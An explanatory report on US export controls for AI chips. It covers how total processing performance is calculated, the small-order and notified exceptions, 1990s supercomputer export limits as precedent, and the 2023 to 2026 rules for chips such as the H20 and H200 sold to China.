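# Licence-Free Exports of Small Quantities of AI Chips and the Line Between Ordinary and Frontier Model Training

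## How AI chip exports are licensed and how computing power is counted

AI chips are processors that carry out many multiplications at once, which is most of the work of building and running an artificial intelligence model. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100, announced in 2022. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted where companies may send such chips. BIS says it worries that foreign militaries and intelligence services, above all China's, would use them to develop AI for weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance.

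A hospital can use an H100 chip to screen drug molecules, and a technology company can wire the same chip to tens of thousands of others to train a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected advanced models to raise productivity in the pharmaceutical industry, but it also feared that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts working instructions for a weapon. Inspecting a chip does not show how it will be used, so a government that wants to let the hospital buy freely while restricting the chips needed to train a frontier model has to base its rules on something it can count.

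### Licences, exceptions and the reach of US rules

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The exporter applies, and BIS decides together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. BIS also publishes in advance how it will review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Under a presumption of approval, officials expect to approve. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way.

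CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked through examples under the October 2023 rules. An application to send an H100 to China would probably be refused, as would one to send it to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, a Chinese company. A Saudi subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud would probably get a licence. For a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company, officials would decide case by case. The decision therefore depended on where the parent company was headquartered as well as where the chip was going. BIS has since changed its policy for some chips, but the licensing process is the same.

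A licence exception lets exporters export a controlled item without applying for a licence if they meet stated conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule contained one for small orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*. It covered up to 26,900,000 units of computing power, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year for each ultimate consignee (the party that counts as the final recipient).

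The rules still apply to a chip after its first sale. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which can need its own licence, as can transferring it to a new holder within the same country. Without these requirements, a Chinese buyer could have a trading company in a third country order the chips.

US export controls also apply to chips that have never been in the United States, which can include H100s because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. For AI chips, the relevant technology is American manufacturing equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on some, so the rule covers almost all advanced chips. BIS uses a similar argument for chip designs. CSET noted that a Chinese firm needs a licence to send the design of a controlled chip to a foreign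 factory if the firm used American software to create it.

As of December 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to most countries that the US lists on national-security or missile-technology grounds or places under an arms embargo. China is in the embargoed group, Country Group D:5. A rule that took effect on 19 November added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Officials thought chips sent to those five countries were more likely than usual to be diverted elsewhere. Exporters can still deliver chips there without a licence to companies headquartered in the US if they report the deliveries. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also formally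 removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for exports to every country. BIS had never enforced that rule and had announced in May 2025 that it would drop it.

### Total processing performance

The unit in which BIS counts is total processing performance (TPP). It belongs to entry 3A090 of the US control list, which BIS recast in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a Federal Register notice of 2023. The technical notes to the entry define it as

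TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers by convention count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. In practice, the result is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, so a chip has a different speed for each length. CSET describes the procedure as calculating the result for every length the chip supports and keeping the highest.

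Nvidia's published speeds for the H100 give the following.

| Length of numbers | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 4,288 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 15,824 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 |

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold at which a data-centre chip needs a regular licence regardless of its other features. Nvidia's data sheet lists an 8-bit speed of 3,958, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. BIS counts only "dense" calculation, with nothing skipped, so the speed used to calculate TPP is half the advertised one. The 15,800 figure applies to the version of the H100 that large clusters use. Nvidia also sells a slower plug-in card under the same name, with a TPP of about 12,100.

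Licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment and report the total, according to the August 2026 text of the regulations reprinted on CustomsMobile. Dividing that total by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents, a convenient unit for comparing different chips. Splitting one strong chip into several weaker ones on the same circuit board does not lower the count, because BIS counts the board as a whole.

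Taking the highest value across bit lengths stops a designer from avoiding the rule with a chip that is slow at 16 bits and very fast at 8. If BIS measured speed only at 16 bits, the rule would miss that chip, even though it would be powerful for a buyer who trained models in 8-bit numbers. Multiplying speed by bit length keeps the maximum from simply favouring the shortest numbers. For years, halving the length of the numbers roughly doubled a chip's speed, so the product hardly changed, as the bottom two rows of the table show.

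Newer chips break that pattern because their speed more than doubles when the bit length is halved. If a chip becomes *s* times faster with each halving, its TPP is multiplied by *s*/2. Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra chip about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its TPP is based on its 4-bit speed and is about 1.5 times what its 8-bit speed would give. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts Nvidia's later Rubin chip at 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which makes its TPP at least 2.2 times its 16-bit value.

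Under a limit expressed in TPP, the effect of this depends on the number format a user trains in. A university that still uses 16-bit numbers and fills its allowance with Rubin chips gets less than half the usable speed it would have got from H100s. A developer who can train in 4-bit numbers does much better, because the maximum number of operations per second for a given TPP is the TPP divided by the bit length, which is four times as high at 4 bits as at 16. Four-bit operations are less precise, so the real advantage is smaller than fourfold, and how much smaller depends on training methods that are still changing.

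American officials have faced a similar problem before. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, a 2006 Federal Register notice, they abandoned an earlier measure of computer speed because it could no longer distinguish ordinary machines built from cheap processors from the specialised ones they cared about. The earlier measure took operations on short numbers into account.

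TPP also leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with neighbouring chips, both of which matter a good deal for running finished models. The research group Epoch AI has built an index that includes them. The group's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who watched only a speed measure such as TPP would have missed much of that growth.

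### From chips to training compute

An AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training means repeatedly feeding data through the program and adjusting the weights until the output is good. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two main stages of training for language models. The first is pretraining on a large amount of text. The second is reinforcement learning, which teaches the model skills such as writing code, solving science problems and behaving as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts an existing model to a narrower job, such as predicting how proteins bind. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. A drug-discovery group may do all of these, mostly on a small scale.

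Researchers measure the work that goes into training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Take 1,000 H100s running for 90 days. The peak speed at 16 bits is 989 trillion operations per second, or 9.89 × 10^14. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. With utilisation at 40 per cent, a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, the calculation is

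1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

At 30 per cent utilisation, the estimate falls to 2.3 × 10^24. If the developer instead trains at 8 bits with the original utilisation, the original estimate doubles to 6.2 × 10^24. An outsider who knows exactly how many chips a buyer owns can still be wrong about the training compute by a factor of two or three.

A limit on chip sales caps the rate of computing but not how long the chips can run. The same 1,000 chips do about four times as much computing in a year as in 90 days. The limit restrains the size of a model only because competition makes developers unwilling to wait. The field moves so fast that few will let a training run go on for years.

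### Four things a rule can limit

Governments have tried four ways of separating ordinary from frontier use, and an exporter can check very different things under each.

The power of a single chip is the easiest to check. The exporter can read it from a data sheet before shipping, though the data sheet doesn't show how many more such chips the buyer will connect to it. But CSET reports that factories making chips to a customer's design cannot screen the design files for TPP and rely mainly on the customer's word. In 2023 BIS gave them a rough substitute, requiring them to investigate further if a design will go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

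A rule can instead limit the quantity sold to one buyer. The exporter knows how much it has shipped to a buyer under one name, but cannot see what other sellers have delivered or whether two names belong to the same buyer.

A third option is to rely on the customer's stated use. The exporter can ask what the chips are for and judge whether the answer is plausible for that customer, but cannot monitor how the chips are used after delivery. The November 2026 rule relies partly on use, because its licence requirement for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

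The last kind of limit is on the compute used to train the resulting model, which is closest to what governments fear. The model does not exist at the time of sale, so the exporter can use the formula above to calculate how much computing the ordered chips could do in a given time, but cannot observe what the buyer will train. The AI Diffusion Rule used this kind of limit for exports of the models themselves, restricting the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

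The easiest measure to check is therefore the least informative about frontier training. In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the quantity of chips was a workable compromise, because the most advanced models need large clusters, which require many chips.

### The largest training runs in 2026

How well that compromise works depends on how much more computing power frontier training uses than a small order of chips can supply. In a chart of Epoch AI's estimates that Our World in Data published on 2 December 2026, the highest figure is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. That is roughly 300 times the total in the worked example. The 1,000 H100s in that example would need about 75 years to match it, and a developer would need about 300,000 H100s to do so in 90 days. The previous highest estimate in Epoch's listing was about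 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

These numbers are uncertain. Where a developer publishes no total, Epoch estimates it from the model's design and data, from the hardware and an assumed utilisation, or, failing those, from the model's test scores. Epoch grades each result, and according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the true value should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, depending on the grade, with 90 per cent confidence. For GPT-6 Astra, the narrowest range would be about 3 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^27, and the widest 3 × 10^25 to 2.9 × 10^28. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, and many of those are the newest leading models, so a larger run than Astra's may well have taken place.

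Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. If that continues, a FLOP threshold set at the frontier will be at a fifth of the frontier after one year and a twenty-fifth after two.

However, the biggest run is an unreliable guide to how much computing power a frontier model needs. In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN pointed out on LessWrong. Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the company said only "most", which seems right. He also lowered his own guess for the company's mid-sized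 Opus 4 series from about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power to about 25,000. The size of that revision shows how uncertain the guess is, as does its basis in an outsider's inference from prices and hardware. But if the new figure is anywhere near correct, a developer can reach the frontier with less than a tenth of the chips that a 90-day run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would take.

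## The supercomputer export limits of the 1990s

American officials had already used a number to separate ordinary from dangerous computing when they limited supercomputer exports in the 1990s. They let any computer below a stated speed leave the country without a licence, and they kept raising that speed as the industry advanced.

In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed to define a supercomputer as a machine that could do 160 million operations a second on decimal numbers, the peak speed of the Cray-1. That threshold was already becoming outdated when the 1990s began. Within five years of the proposal, firms that made desktop workstations were finding that the supercomputer rules covered their products, and an employee of one, Silicon Graphics, complained about it to Bill Clinton when he visited. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study commissioned by the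 Commerce and Defense departments, recounts this history and became the main argument for the rules that followed.

### Speed limits by country and by user

Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which combined a machine's speeds on several kinds of arithmetic into one figure. Like TPP, this was a theoretical maximum, adjusted for the length of the numbers, that an exporter could calculate from the hardware alone. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip came to about 408 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office). A 2,000-MTOPS machine therefore had the theoretical speed of about five such computers.

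The licence limit was 195 MTOPS in 1991 and 1,500 in 1994. In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, replaced it with a system of four country groups in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). GAO lists the terms.

| Tier | Countries | Speed allowed without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | Any |
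| 2 | 106, including South Korea, South Africa and Latin America | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Up to 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military users and weapons programmes |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Practically none |

The number of computer licences Commerce approved quickly fell, from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, while exports grew rapidly. Between January 1996 and September 1997, GAO counted 77 machines of at least 2,000 MTOPS that went to China, all without individual licences.

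Exporters to Tier 3 countries now had to decide whether a customer was civilian or military. Some officials and company staff doubted that sellers could tell, especially in China. Records were also poor; one manufacturer, for example, listed "resale" as the end use of several machines. Government inspectors could visit a computer after delivery, but this confirmed only its location, and Energy Department laboratory staff thought it was easy to hide what a computer was doing.

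The system failed publicly in 1997, when it emerged that companies had sent computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China, as GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) recounts. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million. Congress responded by requiring advance notice. From February 1998, under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), a company had to notify the Bureau before sending a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Government agencies then had ten days to object, and if any did, the sale needed a licence. The civilian allowance remained, but officials could now check the buyer against intelligence that the seller did not have.

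### A lower and an upper bound

Goodman and his co-authors wanted a repeatable way to choose the limit. They started from three premises: some problems important to national security need very fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can control the machines. If all three hold, the right limit lies between two bounds.

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer whose spread nobody can control. Small machines sold in large numbers through resellers are hard to track. The authors estimated that control was lost about two years after a model went on sale, when the first buyers replaced their machines and the maker no longer knew where the old ones went. If hostile countries already had a faster computer, its speed became the lower bound instead. The authors put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995.

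To set the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues asked people who did military computing for the smallest machine that could still do their work. The answer often depended on time, since breaking a code may be worthless if it takes a week. The upper bound is the lowest of these requirements that is still above the uncontrollable level. They found a cluster of research and weapons-development work starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a cluster of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000.

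A defensible limit in 1995 therefore lay between roughly 5,000 and 7,000. A cautious government would choose the bottom, while one that cared more about sales could choose the top without military loss, because no known application fell within that range. The civilian limit of 7,000 for Tier 3 fits this reasoning, but the military limit of 2,000 was well below the paper's estimate of what could be controlled, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at it.

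Once engineers have solved a problem on a given machine, any comparable machine can solve it again, and better methods slowly reduce the speed needed. Meanwhile, the speed of ordinary computers on sale keeps rising and eventually passes the requirement. After that, no limit can hold the application back, because a limit below the requirement would have to control machines that are on sale everywhere, and a limit above it would let the necessary machine through.

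When that happens, the government has to give up the application and defend the next most demanding one, if there is one. The paper forecast that the lower bound would reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before 2000, so the market would overtake the start of both clusters within five years. The first premise would then fail, and with it the reason for a limit, unless new and more demanding military uses appeared. The paper said the system could also collapse if manufacturers stopped building special fast machines and sold ordinary parts that customers could combine into fast ones.

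Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker. There were many military applications, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and too demanding for computers that export controls could not effectively restrict.

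### The increases and GAO's objections

In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) made the first increase after that. The largest increases came in its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), its *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) and a further rule in March 2002.

| Date | Limit for Tier 3 (MTOPS) |
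|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military |
| August 1999 | Military limit rises to 6,500 |
| Before October 2000 | Civilian limit has reached 20,000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The Tier 2 limit rose from 10,000 to 33,000 and then, in October 2000, to 45,000. Three months later the Bureau abolished the tier and moved its countries into Tier 1.

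The October 2000 rule also ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers. The Bureau of Export Administration explained that there had been two limits because computers with eight processors had been harder to get and assemble than computers with four. By 2000 the parts for both were on sale around the world. The separate military limit ended because the hardware market had changed, although Chinese and Russian armed forces were no less of a concern than before.

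GAO objected to nearly every step of this reasoning. In 1998 it complained that Goodman and his co-authors had called machines uncontrollable without measuring whether they were. They gave no estimate of what control would cost, and their figure for how many units were too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. Nor had anyone studied what particular countries would do with faster computers. The Energy Department did so in June 1998. It concluded that India and Pakistan, having just gathered data from test explosions, might now make better use in their nuclear programmes of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, which the 1995 reasoning already treated as uncontrollable.

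GAO did not accept that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were already widely available to Tier 3 countries. It looked for foreign manufacturers willing to sell them there without restrictions and found hardly any. Commerce replied that this test was left over from the Cold War, that the number of machines in circulation worldwide mattered more than who had made them, and that computers were not the "choke point" in making weapons. Defense said it had considered the risks in 1995 and had drawn on sources besides the study. GAO asked both departments for evidence and received none that it thought addressed its objections.

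The next round was more specific because Congress now required the president to justify each increase in a report covering foreign availability, every military use up to the new limit, and the effect of those uses on American security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) shows that officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001, and officials set the limit slightly above that. The president's report covered 22 military applications, but the 1998 study that officials had used to write it listed 172 that had run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 between the old civilian limit and the new one.

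Defense answered that the report was only meant to give examples, since the military uses that benefit from fast computers were "almost ubiquitous" and many could run on almost any computer. Commerce added that the best protection was to make sure American forces had the best computers. GAO was right that the assessment required by law was missing, and neither reply supplied it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made similar complaints about the increase to 190,000, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) made them about the limit that replaced it.

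Commerce had the better case on the larger question of whether the old limits could have held, and the best evidence for it came from GAO.

### Linking ordinary computers

By 2000, researchers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, from computer parts that anyone could buy. The fastest mass-market processor that August was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The ratings of about twenty such processors add up to 70,000, although a cluster does less useful work than its total suggests because its machines spend time handing out tasks and exchanging results.

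The rule applied to each machine separately, so none of the computers in such a cluster needed a licence. GAO called the system ineffective for this reason, and Commerce and Defense broadly agreed. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". They found that linking computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost and could produce about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines.

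Clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, their owners had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, though the analysts pointed out that skilled labour was cheap in China and India. A limit on single machines could still work for problems that cannot be divided into parts that run side by side, but nobody in government had worked out which important military problems were of this kind.

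A buyer could also order a machine with four processor slots but only one processor, then fill the other slots later. In 1998, GAO asked whether countries of concern were upgrading American machines past the limit and received no evidence that they were. The 2025 small-order exception avoids both problems because its yearly limit applies to the buyer's total, regardless of how the chips are connected.

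### The new unit of 2006

Replacing MTOPS took until April 2006. The United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, adopted a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. It counts only calculations on 64-bit decimal numbers, the kind that most scientific simulation uses, and multiplies the speed by a weight:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak 64-bit speed

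The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers. It is 0.3 for all other processors, a rough allowance for the smaller share of their peak speed that they achieved in practice. The licence limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a vector machine reached at a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

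MTOPS had counted operations on short numbers, which overstated the scientific usefulness of cheap processors by up to a factor of two. Officials had also considered counting processors or measuring the speed of memory and connections. According to the Federal Register notice, all the alternatives either were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. TPP counts operations on short numbers again, because a unit suited to bomb simulations is a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for AI.

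The new unit did not solve the problem of clusters. One official reason for setting the 2006 limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second was that China already had clusters of ordinary computers on the list of the world's 500 fastest. The limit also became outdated, and the Bureau of Industry and Security was still raising it in 2016. A single H100, even at the lower weight, performs about 20 trillion weighted operations per second, some 27 times the 2006 limit.

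### What a fixed number could do

Between 1996 and 2002 the civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Officials struggled to keep up with that pace even with frequent reviews. Congress had required a 180-day wait before the threshold for advance notice could rise, so the notice level of 28,000 announced in August 2000 took effect on 26 February 2001. By then the Bureau had published a licence limit of 85,000.

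Some experts wanted to index the limit so that it would rise automatically. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) contains an early version of the idea. By 2000, the proposals included tying the limit to a place on the list of the 500 fastest computers, or to a multiple of the speed of a processor then in mass production. An official objected that the version based on sales had nothing to do with national security. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the limits the government set by hand, by taking the manufacturers' forecast and adding a little.

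Whether a limit on AI chips should rise in the same way depends on its purpose. A limit meant to preserve a lead over rivals has to rise as fast as the compute used to train frontier models. If the aim is to withhold a particular ability, such as help with designing a weapon, the compute needed for it will probably fall as methods improve, and each increase in the limit makes that ability easier to get.

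## Exempting weaker chips rather than small orders, 2023 to 2026

The first AI chip controls, in October 2022, set limits per chip, as the supercomputer rules had done. A chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but did AI arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced. The sales were legal, but CSET recounts that BIS believed such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS rewrote the limits a year after the first controls.

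### The October 2023 limits

The new rule dropped the test of link speed. A chip's treatment now depended on its TPP, its performance density, and whether its maker had "designed or marketed" it for data centres. The density formula is

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only processing circuits made with the three-dimensional transistors that factories use from roughly the 16-nanometre generation onwards. Memory stacked beside the processor does not count. An H100 has about 814 square millimetres of these circuits, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.

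CSET thinks officials were worried that Chinese companies would train large models on a greater number of chips that each stayed below the TPP limit of 4,800. Lowering the limit to 1,600 would have dealt with that, but it would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density separates new chips from old ones, because newer manufacturing fits more computing into the same area.

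| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Regular licence |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Regular licence |
| Data centre | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Eligible for an exception |
| Data centre | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Eligible for an exception |
| Other, such as gaming | 4,800 or more | Any | Eligible for an exception |

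Chips outside all five rows need no licence under these limits. To qualify, a data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs a density below 3.2, and so an area of at least about 750 square millimetres. This is close to the largest chip a factory can print in one piece. A designer can still avoid the licence requirement, but only by using almost as much silicon for a weak chip as for an H100.

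Gaming chips needed separate treatment because rendering game graphics and training a model use much the same arithmetic. Nvidia's mid-range RTX 4070 has a TPP of about 1,860 and a density of about 6.3, so it would have needed a regular licence if it had counted as a data-centre chip. The faster RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300 and fell into the last row of the table. Nvidia soon released a slower version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

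BIS and exporters' lawyers decide whether a chip is for data centres by looking at its features, such as a socket for fast connections to other chips, and at the maker's press releases and data sheets. The features are decent evidence of how well the chip will work in a large cluster, but the seller chooses how to market it. Classifying chips this way also doesn't stop a buyer from installing large numbers of gaming cards in a server room.

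### How the two exceptions work

The exception for these chips was called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). Suppose an exporter wants to send some RTX 4090s to a university in Shanghai. It first checks that the chip falls in one of the eligible rows and that no other rule bars the buyer. It then notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) through the online system for licence applications at least 25 days before shipping. On the form, it selects "Export License Application" and enters "NAC" in the box for special purposes, according to the filing instructions on the BIS page *License exceptions*.

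BIS and the other agencies then review the sale. They can let it go ahead under the exception, or BIS can tell the exporter that it needs a regular licence. McClafferty and Mince (2024), in *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, warned exporters not to assume that clearance would routinely follow after the 25 days. CSET calls the procedure an expedited licence, which describes it better than "exception".

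The same cards can go to a university in Vietnam without any notification. The October 2023 rule had extended the controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and officials had less reason to examine every gaming card sold there. At first NAC covered these shipments too. In April 2024 a Federal Register rule gave the version without notification its own name, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). The Census Bureau, which collects export declarations, then issued a notice to exporters, *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024).

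The location of the buyer's headquarters also matters. In 2023, CSET gave the example of a Vietnamese subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu, which could receive an RTX 4090 without a licence. By January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security was describing NAC, which requires notification, as the exception for companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever they operate. ACA did not cover exports to these companies.

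ACA covers transfers inside China, so once a chip has entered the country, its holder can pass it to another Chinese company without notifying BIS, unless a separate rule bars the recipient or the use. Because the notification describes only the first delivery, ten buyers could each import a modest number of cards and one of them could later acquire them all.

### The questions behind a notification

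In January 2025 BIS published the points that agencies consider when they review a NAC notification. They include whether the chip is eligible and whether its TPP exceeds 2,800 or its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it fetches data, exceeds 1,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Agencies also consider whether the buyer has ties to a military or intelligence organisation that raise security or human rights concerns.

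The other points are about scale and control. One is whether the buyer will join the chips into a data-centre cluster, or use them as samples or in a standalone machine such as a workstation. If they are going into a data centre, its size also matters. The last is whether a company headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries will keep the chips for its own internal use.

BIS also required exporters to list everything the buyer had received approval for under NAC or a licence in the past 12 months, state the total TPP of the finished cluster, and say whether outsiders would use it, for example through a cloud service. BIS expected the new procedure to speed up reviews and let more notifications through at the first attempt.

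None of this appears in the chip limits, and the exporter files the same notification for a researcher's workstation as for a cluster of 10,000 cards. But officials plainly thought the two sales were different, and they asked for a running total for each buyer over a year. This is close to the small-order exception that the same rule created for other countries, except that here officials considered the total without being bound by it.

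### Small quantities in China, large quantities elsewhere

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not give China a quantity allowance because it had determined that military and intelligence services in countries of concern could use "even small quantities" of advanced chips to improve their military capabilities. In other countries, it was mainly concerned with clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, and with the chance that chips or models would be stolen or passed on to China.

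These are separate threats. An army that wants to run a trained model to identify targets, or to improve a weapons calculation, may need a few dozen chips. A yearly allowance of 1,700 would supply it many times over, even if every buyer reported honestly. The same allowance carries much less of that risk when it goes to a hospital in a country that BIS trusts more, and it would still leave the hospital far short of a frontier training cluster.

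The argument is good, but it does not support the limits BIS set for China. If a few dozen strong chips are dangerous there, so are a few hundred weak ones, unless the work cannot be split among that many chips. The October 2023 limits let weak data-centre chips into China in any number. At best, they made computing power more expensive for Chinese buyers. That is useful against someone building a huge cluster, but it matters much less to an army that needs little computing power.

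### The H20

Soon after the October 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down H100, for China. The H20's 8-bit speed is 296 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Dividing that by the H100's 814 square millimetres of silicon gives a density of 2.9. Both figures are slightly below the thresholds, 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density, at which the exporter would have had to notify BIS.

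It takes about seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. At Nvidia's rated power of 400 watts for an H20 and 700 for an H100, the seven use four times as much electricity. A company with enough money and power can overcome this serious handicap. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia reported selling $4.6 billion worth of H20s. Even at $15,000 apiece, which is probably too high, that would be about 300,000 chips, or some 45,000 H100-equivalents, in three months.

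Nvidia had also not restricted the features that the rule did not measure. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, higher than the H100's 3,350, and its links to neighbouring chips are as fast as the H100's, because BIS had dropped the link-speed test that led Nvidia to slow the H800. Fast memory makes the H20 much better at running finished models than would be expected from its TPP. Its memory bandwidth was four times the level that prompted a question in NAC reviews, but the question did not apply because the chip's arithmetic was too slow to require a notification.

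In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Officials said they were addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, so the concern was again what many chips could do together. They imposed the requirement directly on the company and did not change the published limits. By August they were granting licences for some sales.

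### Case-by-case review for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, then opened the possibility of selling China chips far stronger than the H20. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Its two examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

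| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Limit of January 2026 | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The limits fit particular products, as they did in 2000, when officials set the supercomputer limit a little above a machine that manufacturers were about to sell. The MI325X falls below the TPP limit by less than one per cent.

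In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licence applications to export chips such as the H200 to China, provided the exporter meets a long list of conditions. The change did not exempt these chips from needing a licence. The presumption of denial still applies if an application includes neither the required certification nor a commitment to supply it before export. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year.

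The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from comparable or better chips for American users. It must also certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, who will rent the chips remotely. Before each shipment leaves the country, a laboratory headquartered in the United States with no stake in the sale must confirm the chips' specifications, though it may test a sample.

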